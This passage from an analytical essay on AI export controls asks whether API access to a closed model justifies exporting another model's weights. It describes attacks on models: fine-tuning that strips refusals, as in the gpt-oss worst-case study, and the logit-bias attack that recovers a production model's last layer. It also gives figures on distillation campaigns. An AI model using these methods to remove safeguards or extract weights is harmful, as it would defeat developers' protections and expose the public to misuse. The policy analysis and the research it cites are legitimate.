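| Someone publishes a model that scores 72 | Free | Free | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| The government makes M's owner shut out foreigners | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
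| M's owner offers a successor that scores 85, by API only | Licence needed | Free | Licence needed | Free |

If API access counts as public availability, M's owner can free M's weights from the control by selling subscriptions to a better model. Every company behind the leader could send its weights abroad without a licence, so the control would cover only the most capable model on the market, and only until someone launched a better one. A government would seem to have little reason to adopt such a control.

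A different problem arises in the row where M's owner shuts out foreigners. N's owner needs a licence again, but any copies of N that it sent abroad while M was available stay there, so the government would have allowed an irreversible export on the basis of a service that could be withdrawn.

### How the rule turned scores into operations

The comparison of scores simplifies Note 2, under which nobody had to test N at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security converted capability into training operations in three steps:

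1. Officials identify the most capable published model, using an aggregate of benchmarks.
2. They estimate how many operations it would take to train a model that capable with the most efficient published methods. Call this number C.
3. The exporter counts the operations it used to train its own closed model. If the count is lower than C, the model is exempt.

The entry covered only models trained with at least 10^26 operations, so a company needed a licence if the number of operations used to train its model reached both 10^26 and C. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so C was probably below that threshold and the exemption probably spared no one from needing a licence at first.

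Suppose matching the open-weight model's score of 60 would take 2 × 10^26 operations, and N's owner used 4 × 10^26. N's owner would then need a licence. If API access counted as public availability, officials would instead estimate the operations needed to match M's score of 75. If that estimate were 6 × 10^26, N would be exempt. Comparing scores gives the same results.

Training operations and capability don't always match. If N's owner had a secret training method and reached 70 with only 1.5 × 10^26 operations, N would be exempt even though it was better than any model people could download. Another company might use 3 × 10^26 operations inefficiently and get a model that scored 55. It would need a licence to export that model, even though anyone could download a better one for free. BIS gave secret methods as one reason the best closed models were ahead of the best open ones, so using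 operations to stand in for capability was likely to give the wrong result for some of the most important models.

There were practical reasons to measure models by training operations. Developers set a budget of operations before training, so a company can predict whether it will need a licence. It learns the model's scores only afterwards, and they depend on the choice of tests. BIS called operations a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. An exporter could use official guidance to decide whether the exemption applied, or ask BIS to classify the model.

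BIS also wanted the exemption to be stable, so under its rule C does not fall when training methods improve. Suppose a researcher publishes a method that halves the operations needed to reach a score of 60, from 2 × 10^26 to 10^26. C stays at 2 × 10^26, and a company that used 1.5 × 10^26 keeps its exemption. But the company can use the new method to train a much better model with the same number of operations, and that model is exempt too. Until open-weight developers caught up, closed models could be well ahead of any published model and still not need a licence.

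A further provision concerned models trained on other models' outputs. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single other model, its developer had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. Suppose N's owner used 0.8 × 10^26 operations, a quarter of them on text generated by M, and M's owner had used 6 × 10^26 to train M. N's count would rise to at least 6.8 × 10^26, and its owner would need a licence.

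Training N on M's outputs could therefore bring N under the control, but access to M through an API could never remove N from it. The two provisions are consistent, though N's owner might call them unfair, because BIS was trying to control powerful weights. A company can get weights by training a model on M's answers, but not by subscribing to M and reading them.

### Satellite pictures of Israel

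In 1996 Congress passed the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which limits how much detail American companies may show in satellite pictures of Israel. A US agency may license a company to collect or distribute such pictures only if they are "no more detailed or precise" than those already available from commercial sources. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) determines what is available. According to its *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020), NOAA looks for the level of detail that is "readily and consistently available in sufficient quantities from non-U.S. sources".

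The limit is a ground sample distance, roughly the width of ground one pixel covers. It stood at 2 metres from 1998 until July 2020, when NOAA changed it to 0.4 metres. A four-metre car is two pixels long at the old limit and ten at the new one, and a picture of the same area now contains 25 times as many pixels.

*Kyl-Bingaman Update* (Brothers, 2020) described how NOAA had tested the availability of satellite pictures of Israel. Officials contacted 16 satellite operators and resellers. Five sold pictures of Israel with a resolution finer than 2 metres, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer or none at all. The officials obtained 12 sample images and had each one analysed twice, independently. The analyses found that the true resolution differed from the advertised one by about 6 centimetres on average. The finest sample had a resolution of 0.4 metres, which became the limit. A few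 foreign companies had or would soon have finer pictures, but NOAA did not find these readily or consistently available.

NOAA did not count pictures from companies whose own governments limited the resolution they could sell. It also counted pictures the same way whatever type of sensor had taken them. In these respects the law uses a capability test. An American company may sell a 0.4-metre picture because customers can get that much detail from someone else, whether or not anyone else can get the company's satellite.

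The test works because the law restricts images, and NOAA compares those images with ones available elsewhere. If a foreign company sells a 0.4-metre image of an Israeli airbase, an American image of the same base at the same resolution reveals little more. The American company keeps its satellite when it sells the image, and nobody would treat the foreign image as a reason to let the company export the satellite.

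An AI model's answers are like a satellite's pictures, and its weights are like the satellite itself. If the law restricted the answers that American companies may give foreigners, a foreign company's API would be a sensible baseline, because both companies would be supplying answers. It is a poor baseline for N's weights, because a customer who receives them can produce new answers without N's owner.

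Pictures are also unusually easy to compare, because officials can check a single number, resolution, to within a few centimetres. Resolution does not capture everything that matters about a picture, but no comparable number exists for a model's answers. An AI version of the amendment might have to set separate limits for, say, biology and hacking, and officials would have to test foreign services for each.

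The test also depends on how often officials repeat it. The limit stayed at 2 metres for more than two decades while satellites improved (Michigan Public, 2023). NOAA reviewed it in 2018 and again in 2020. By then, according to Brothers, 12 companies in eight foreign countries operated satellites with finer sensors. A limit on AI answers would go out of date much faster.

### When the only other supplier is American

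NOAA counts only foreign sources in applying the amendment, so M would not help N's owner under a similar law for AI answers. The general rules for private satellites are less strict about American competitors. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the Commerce Department puts each new satellite system into one of three tiers, according to who already sells "substantially the same" data. Under the rules, data are "substantially the same" if they are a market substitute, considering factors such as resolution, how often the satellite can take pictures, and restrictions from foreign governments.

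| Who already sells equivalent data? | Tier | Conditions on the new system |
|---|---|---|
| A source without a US licence, such as a foreign company | 1 | Standard conditions, including the limit for Israel |
| Only companies with a US licence | 2 | The same, plus orders to limit collection or distribution for a time |
| Nobody | 3 | The same as Tier 2, plus any temporary conditions that the defence or state secretary requires |

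The difference between Tiers 1 and 2 depends on whether the government can still control the supply of pictures. When all the sellers are American, the government can order every one of them to stop selling during a crisis. That order would achieve little if a foreign company sold equivalent pictures. Once foreign companies do, the department can move a system from Tier 2 to Tier 1, and the American company no longer has to obey such orders.

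A similar scheme could work for APIs if Congress gave BIS power over remote access, as the House bill would. If a foreign company offered a service equivalent to N's, the government would have little reason to restrict foreign use of N. If only M matched it, both owners could serve foreigners but would have to be ready to cut them off on request. The government would thus consider M's API in decisions about N's API, but N's owner would gain no new grounds for exporting the weights, just as a satellite company in Tier 1 gets permission to operate its satellite but not to sell it abroad.

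## What holding the weights allows that API access does not

M's API is a fair baseline for a decision about N only to the extent that M's subscribers can already do what someone holding N's weights could. The holder could alter N, run it unobserved, keep it after its owner objects, give copies to other people and study its internals. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) gives a similar list of the properties that distinguish open models. These abilities matter a great deal for some purposes, but a criminal who wants a convincing scam email may need none of them.

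### Altering the model

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and providers of served models can add filters. An ordinary subscriber cannot change either safeguard, but someone who holds the weights can leave the filters off and train the model further until it stops refusing. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work onerous. However, Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get round the safeguards on served models at a fairly high rate.

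Most reasons for altering a model are harmless. A hospital may want one that writes medical notes in its own format, and speakers of a minority language may want one that handles their language properly.

In August 2025 OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study of how much harm altering a model could add. OpenAI was preparing to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and the researchers first tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. Further training cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero while largely preserving its abilities. The researchers also trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with a web browser and specialist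 data, and another to be good at hacking.

They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with three open-weight models from Chinese companies. The biology version did as follows:

| Test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
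| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why an unpublished procedure failed | Worse | Clearly better |

Training for hacking achieved much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 practice challenges, but its score on professional-level ones rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. These results are for models from mid-2025, and newer ones are much better at hacking.

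On the biology tests, gpt-oss seems to add almost nothing compared with o3, which did better on three of the four. Wallace and colleagues say it may add a little compared with the three other open-weight models. But they did not retrain those models for harm or give them the same tools, so an attacker could get more out of them than their scores suggest. Gpt-oss therefore probably added less than the table implies.

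The comparison with o3 has a different weakness. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by defeating the safeguards. The test shows that gpt-oss was less capable than o3, but because the public could not use that version, it does not show that o3's customers could already get the same help.

OpenAI also used o3 to judge how dangerous gpt-oss was in absolute terms, because it had already found o3 to be below its "High" level of risk. By then it was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. If OpenAI had used ChatGPT Agent as the baseline, gpt-oss would probably have seemed to add even less risk, but only because a more dangerous service existed.

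A developer can make altering the weights less useful by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this resists harmful retraining ten times better than defences added afterwards. But OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well on biology as a comparable model trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues think filtering works better when it removes a whole field of science than when it removes a niche topic. If filtering can be made reliable, someone who holds N's weights would gain less from being able to retrain N.

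### Fine-tuning through an API

Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples. The provider hosts the new version, as *Surgery* (2026) describes. If M's owner offered this, a law firm could upload 5,000 contracts and use a version of M tuned on them, but it would not receive the weights.

The customer can use the same service to weaken the model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that several studies showing how retraining defeats safeguards used providers' own fine-tuning APIs. Screening the uploaded examples is not enough to prevent this. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, 2025) studied eight attacks that basic screening could not detect. Egler built an AI auditor that inspects the examples, tests the model before and after training, and gives the job a risk score. More than 1,400 audits, which also covered five harmless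 jobs, showed that the auditor could detect harmful training before the provider put the model into service. It had more difficulty with harmless jobs that weakened the safeguards by accident.

Such an audit is possible because the provider still has the altered model. The provider can refuse to host the model, monitor how the customer uses it and delete it later. It also decides which kinds of training to offer. Someone who retrains N at home faces none of these checks. A fine-tuning API therefore gives customers a limited power to alter a model, and none of the other four powers.

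OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, lists both enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights as changes that can require a fresh safety review. That seems right, since either can make the earlier tests out of date. If the review turns out to have missed something, though, OpenAI can switch off fine-tuning but can't recall released weights.

A fine-tuning API for M would strengthen the case for exporting N's weights, because some harms that depend on altering a model would already be possible with M. It would strengthen the case less for harms that take months of work, because M's owner would have many chances to notice.

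### Running it unobserved

A company that serves a model through an API can log and screen every prompt. It can also mark the text and images the model produces so that others can recognise them as AI-generated. A customer who has the weights and runs the model on their own machines can leave these marks out, and the model's owner learns nothing about how the customer uses it.

Observation helps only if the provider can recognise misuse. A program's author and a thief may use the same words to ask a model to find flaws in the program. Kapoor and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that closed models are much safer for finding flaws in software. The provider also doesn't see what customers do with the answers.

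Privacy is valuable to honest users too. Hospitals and banks may be unable to send confidential records to another company, and some places have no reliable internet connection. Privacy is perhaps the most useful of the five powers for a foreign military, because a ministry that ran N itself would not have to show its plans to an American company.

Li, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that businesses often use open-weight models through a hosting company's API. The host can then watch for misuse, even though the developer can't. A licence to export N's weights could in principle require the customer to use such a host, but this would work only if the customer complied.

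### Keeping it after the provider objects

A provider can withdraw a model it hosts within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, or replace a faulty version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its widely used GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this rollback with the case of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected gpt-oss, but people who had downloaded the original would not have to install it.

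A company that withdraws a model cannot take back the answers people have already received. Withdrawal also depends on someone noticing the problem and on the company being willing to lose the business, so the power to withdraw is less useful if the company is slow to use it.

The provider's power to withdraw a served model also makes the model less dependable for everyone else. Kapoor and colleagues complain that companies regularly retire closed models, which leaves scientists unable to repeat earlier experiments. A foreign government might want N's weights simply because the US government could not switch them off.

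### Copying it to others

An API subscriber can lend a friend the password, but the model's owner can close the account. Someone who has a model's weights can post a copy online, and everyone who downloads it can do the same. Even if the owner sends the weights to only one customer under a confidentiality agreement, keeping them private depends on that customer's honesty and security.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to March 2026, gives an idea of how far copies spread. 10a Labs found 3,471 models with deliberately removed safeguards and 8,164 repackaged copies, compressed to run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts produced altered models, but three accounts posted 52% of the repackaged copies. Only 24% of the producers also repackaged models. Deleting an original therefore usually leaves copies under other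 accounts, and often on other sites.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The totals are approximate, partly because an AI model sorted the Hugging Face entries. They are good evidence that copies persist, but they are weak evidence about crime and don't show how much harm anyone did.

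Because weights can be copied, an attacker also needs less skill. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that one expert team can strip a model's safeguards and release the result for ordinary users. Even if hardly anybody knows how to retrain N, it would take only one person who does and is willing to share the retrained version.

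### Inspecting its internals

M's subscribers can study its answers but not the calculations that produced them. M's owner can let some auditors see more, but it can choose the auditors and limit what they publish. With the weights, any researcher can trace how the model reaches an answer, or check whether training has removed a piece of dangerous knowledge or only hidden it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for research into how models work. Weights are not enough for every study. Kapoor and colleagues note that finding where a model's biases come from also requires the training data.

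Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, whose providers would be more likely to notice experiments run directly on those models. If N resembled M, publishing N's weights could make M's service easier to attack, a risk that comparing the two models' abilities would not reveal.

### How many people each can reach

These powers are of little use to someone who can't run the model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so just holding the weights would take thirteen data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

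M's owner supplies the chips and the engineers, and a new customer can start within minutes. M may also be the better model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models several months behind the best closed ones. If bad actors need only good answers from a model to cause a harm, M could easily help more of them than N's weights would, unless M's safeguards stopped most of them.

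Some of 10a Labs' findings support this view. About 41% of the altered models and copies it found had between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a good laptop. New applications on GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began when the models became easier to install, some months before the number of altered models surged. People who want a model without safeguards apparently care a good deal about convenience, and an API is usually more convenient than a downloaded model.

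But anyone with N's weights and enough chips can offer the same convenience through their own API, without the safeguards. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an altered version of an open-weight model and sells access to it. Publishing weights can therefore lead to wide API access, while API access does not give anyone the weights (though distillation may let people copy some of the model's abilities).

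Few studies directly compare misuse through APIs with misuse through open weights. *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier count of 212 malicious AI services. Criminals had built such services on both public APIs and altered open-weight models, so banning only one would have left them the other. The count does not show whether the services built on APIs or those built on open weights did more harm.

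Anthropic's account bans are not usefully comparable with the malicious applications that 10a Labs found, because Anthropic counted customers it had stopped and 10a Labs counted programs that any number of people might be using. Misuse of a model that the provider hosts also leaves records with the provider, while misuse on a private machine often leaves none, so even a careful comparison would probably understate the misuse of weights.

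### Marginal risk and its baseline

N's owner relies on the idea of marginal risk when it cites M. The idea was already in a policy brief that several of Kapoor's co-authors wrote before their 2024 paper. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) quotes the brief as measuring risk "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies". Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a method with six steps:

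1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For scam e-mails, the method might favour N's owner, because criminals already write such e-mails with or without M, and spam filters can block them whoever or whatever wrote them. But Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models had added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because people could retrain the models to depict a particular person and get round restrictions that closed services could enforce. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, but that was in February 2024, when models were far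 worse at hacking.

The paper also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. Those studies could still be right about the dangers, but they did not show that open models had increased them.

Closed models therefore belong in the baseline, but officials can include them in two ways. They can compare a world where N's weights are available with the present world, where people already use the closed model M. Or they can compare releasing N's weights with offering N only through an API. The answers can differ because, if M is powerful and poorly guarded, N's weights may add little to what people can already do, even though serving N through a well-guarded API would be much safer than releasing its weights. N's owner will prefer the comparison with M, but a government that could also license N as a service has good reason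 to make both comparisons.

Kapoor and colleagues add that nobody should assume a closed release is safe without checking its safeguards. M should therefore be judged as people can actually use it, with its safeguards on. Suppose M could answer 80 of 100 dangerous questions correctly with its safeguards off, and an altered N could answer 60. If determined attackers can get only 10 correct answers from M's public service, N's weights would add a lot. If they can get 70, N may add very little, at least for attackers who only want answers. M's ability is the same in both cases, so its benchmark score can't show how much N's weights would add.

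The result also depends on who the attacker is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should specify the attacker, including their skill, knowledge, money and time, before running tests. A novice might gain as much from M's answers as from N's weights. A government laboratory that can retrain models might learn little from M but gain a lot from N's weights, which it could adapt in secret.

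### The baselines companies use

AI companies also have to choose a baseline when they define a dangerous level of ability in their safety policies. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, keeps the same baseline.

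ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so this baseline excludes every current chatbot and open-weight model. M's popularity could not make N seem less dangerous under it. A fixed date also prevents companies from gradually raising the baseline through their own releases. However, the baseline does not show whether withholding one more model would still do any good.

OpenAI deals with that problem in a separate provision on marginal risk. If another developer releases a model at the High level or above without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm the release and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The provision doesn't distinguish between releasing weights and offering an API, so an API could count, but only if it lacked comparable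 safeguards, regardless of how many people used it.

Other companies also define risk by comparison or take account of competitors. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets its thresholds for weapons by how much "uplift" a model gives towards carrying out a threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, says that Anthropic's regular risk reports are meant to disclose a model's absolute risk, even when the model adds little risk because of rival models.

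Tse and colleagues would base testing of open-weight releases on how they compare with the best closed models, with the most intensive testing for those that exceed them, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. If M were the best closed model, N would probably fall between the last two groups. But they also recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't control what happens after release. These recommendations can conflict. If the best closed models are already dangerous, a weaker model may be dangerous too once anyone can alter it, and being weaker would be a poor reason to test it lightly.

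They also describe an intermediate approach, which developers used for the model GLM-5.3. Security specialists first tested the model in controlled settings, and wider access and an API followed. The developers published the weights only after completing their safety evaluations, so until then they could still have decided not to.

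## Whether users can rebuild a model from its outputs

M's subscribers don't have its weights, but they could do without them if they could build an equally good model from M's answers. They could try to calculate the weights. In 2024 researchers showed that outsiders could calculate a small part of a commercial model's weights, though far too little for a working copy. Subscribers could also train their own model to imitate M, which is called distillation and produces a different model with some of M's abilities. Or they could wait for another developer to publish a model that matches M. Open-weight developers tend to match the best closed models within a year, possibly with the help of distillation.

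### Calculating the weights

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, and its last layer turns that list into a score for every possible next token. Babbage's list has 2,048 numbers, far fewer than the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary.

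The attack exploits this difference in size. Babbage computes every score in a set as a weighted sum of the same 2,048 numbers, so at most 2,048 sets of scores can be independent. The researchers sent random prompts until every new set was a combination of earlier ones, and counted the independent sets to find how many numbers the model was combining. They could then work out the layer's weights from the same scores, up to a mathematical transformation that the scores do not reveal.

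OpenAI's API gave customers probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let them raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers raised four tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with a fifth, and repeated this for the whole vocabulary.

They also found the length of the list for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but didn't do it. OpenAI had approved the research in advance and confirmed the results. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers suggested, as one defence, preventing customers from raising scores and seeing probabilities in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same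 weakness at about the same time.

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model on which Carlini and colleagues also tested their method, it has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Nobody can run a model with only that layer. They saw "no obvious methodology" for reaching a second layer, and said they did not expect to steal an exact copy of a whole commercial model. Earlier researchers had copied entire networks through queries, but only small ones of a much simpler kind.

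So a subscriber to M might learn something exact about its weights, depending on how much detail M's owner includes in each reply. The number of subscribers makes little difference, since the attack would need only one customer with a few thousand dollars, and even 200 million customers could not carry it out from text alone.

### How distillation works

A company that distils M starts with a model of its own, sends M a large number of prompts and trains its model on the replies. It does not try to find M's weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes several ways of doing this. The company can train its model to copy M's good answers. It can have M grade its model's answers, so that its model learns by trial and error. It can also ask M to write out the reasoning behind an answer, step by step, and train on that as well.

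AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. A company that distils someone else's model, M, gets new weights, perhaps for a model of a different size and design. It has all the powers that come with possessing the new model's weights, but it still has none of those powers over M.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to US senators, describing 25,000 fake accounts linked to the company's Qwen lab (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). In September Anthropic raised its estimate for Alibaba again, to 151 million exchanges. *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (Begeek, 2026) reports that this was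 the largest of five campaigns, which totalled nearly 200 million exchanges.

| Anthropic's disclosure | Accused company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million, between April and June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million |

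The last two figures probably overlap, because Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. ThePrint, an Indian news site, says the report attributed distillation to seven labs in China, including Xiaomi's.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' prompts with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

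In *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, Ruberry (2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. The short report doesn't give the number of accounts or exchanges.

By then the US government had taken the companies' side. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They advised American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they found, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers could work, but customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers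 without knowing it.

Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks direct distillation campaigns may be fairly easy to stop, but that it is harder to stop a lab from buying other people's conversations with a model. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, is pessimistic about stopping distillation at all. Martindale also reports that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

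Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article's rebuttal comes from Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called Anthropic's accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that the whole industry uses distillation. That is true, and Anthropic says so too, but it does not address the allegation about fake accounts.

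### How much the distillers gained

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a lab learned from them. If an average exchange contains 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 300 million tokens. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 50,000 times as many. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would equal about 2% of V3's training data.

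But a small amount of well-chosen data can make a large difference late in training. In January 2025 DeepSeek took several smaller open-weight models and trained them further on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own model R1, which made them much better at mathematics. Those models already knew a lot before the extra training, as any lab's own model would before the lab started to distil M.

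The agencies claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That evidence shows that the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't show how good their models would have been without it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) likewise notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure the role of distillation in China's AI sector.

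Some of the advisory's details are also hard to believe. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3, but not for the original R1. The advisory also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, but that model's weights are open, so Moonshot could have run it on its own machines without an account.

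Anthropic has reasons to emphasise the gains from distillation. It competes with these labs and supports export controls on chips, and it argues that the labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, so that progress doesn't show the controls have failed. Distillation may well have helped, since a lab would be unlikely to collect 151 million exchanges if they were useless. But nobody outside the labs seems to know whether it saved them a few weeks or a year.

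The Harvard Law Review essay predicted that Commerce would defend the June order by arguing that access to a model releases it, because users can distil it. The essay's comparison with reverse engineering holds up fairly well. A distiller needs a capable model of its own, a lot of computing power and, to judge from these cases, hundreds of thousands or millions of exchanges. An ordinary customer sending ten prompts a day would take about 3,500 years to match MiniMax's 13 million. Reverse engineering also reveals how the original program works, while distillation produces a different model that behaves somewhat like the original. The campaigns are a good reason to restrict bulk collection of answers, but they do little to justify treating every answer as an export of the model.

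### How soon other developers catch up

Even if nobody distilled M, another developer might release an open-weight model that was just as good. Researchers usually estimate how long this takes by finding the earliest closed model that matches a new open-weight model's score and counting the months between their release dates. If M came out in January and an open-weight model first matched its score in May, the lag would be four months.

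The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The average gap in score was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found a lag of 3.4 months when GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model. The lag on that index has ranged from 2.2 months to nearly ten.

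The post *How far behind are open models?* gives longer estimates, based on 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. A likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, or on similar ones, which inflates their models' scores. If so, the private benchmarks are the better guide, and the indexes may make open-weight models look less far behind than they are.

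An open model's measured lag behind closed models can depend more on the test than on the model. On yaroslavvb's chart, DeepSeek V4 Pro has the smallest lag, 2.2 months behind Claude Sonnet 4.6. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* used another set of results to calculate that it was five months behind some closed models and eight or nine behind others. DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, has the largest lag on yaroslavvb's chart, 9.8 months behind Claude 3 Opus. But SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* matches it with GPT-4o, which came out two months after Opus, so the lag shrinks to a little over seven months.

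An average can also hide the ability that worries a government most. Ruberry reports that by the end of September 2026, Anthropic was warning that Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Less than four months earlier, Commerce had ordered Anthropic to keep Mythos 5 from foreigners. A model like GLM-5.3 would have been a more useful comparison for Anthropic in June than GPT-5.5 was.

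It is hard to tell how much of this catching up is independent. According to the agencies, Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026. Where GLM-5.3's abilities came from makes no difference to someone who wants to use it, but it matters to a government considering API restrictions. Shutting distillers out of M would slow a lab that depends on M's answers but would do little to slow one with good researchers and enough chips.

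### Insurance quotes and the database behind them

The American trade-secret case Compulife v. Newman concerned a company that sold software for comparing life insurance and ran a website where anyone could get free quotes from its secret database. Competitors hired a hacker, whose bot collected millions of quotes from the site, creating a partial copy of the database. The site had no user agreement at the time, according to Proskauer's *Court rules that scraping of public data by competitor constitutes trade secret* (2024).

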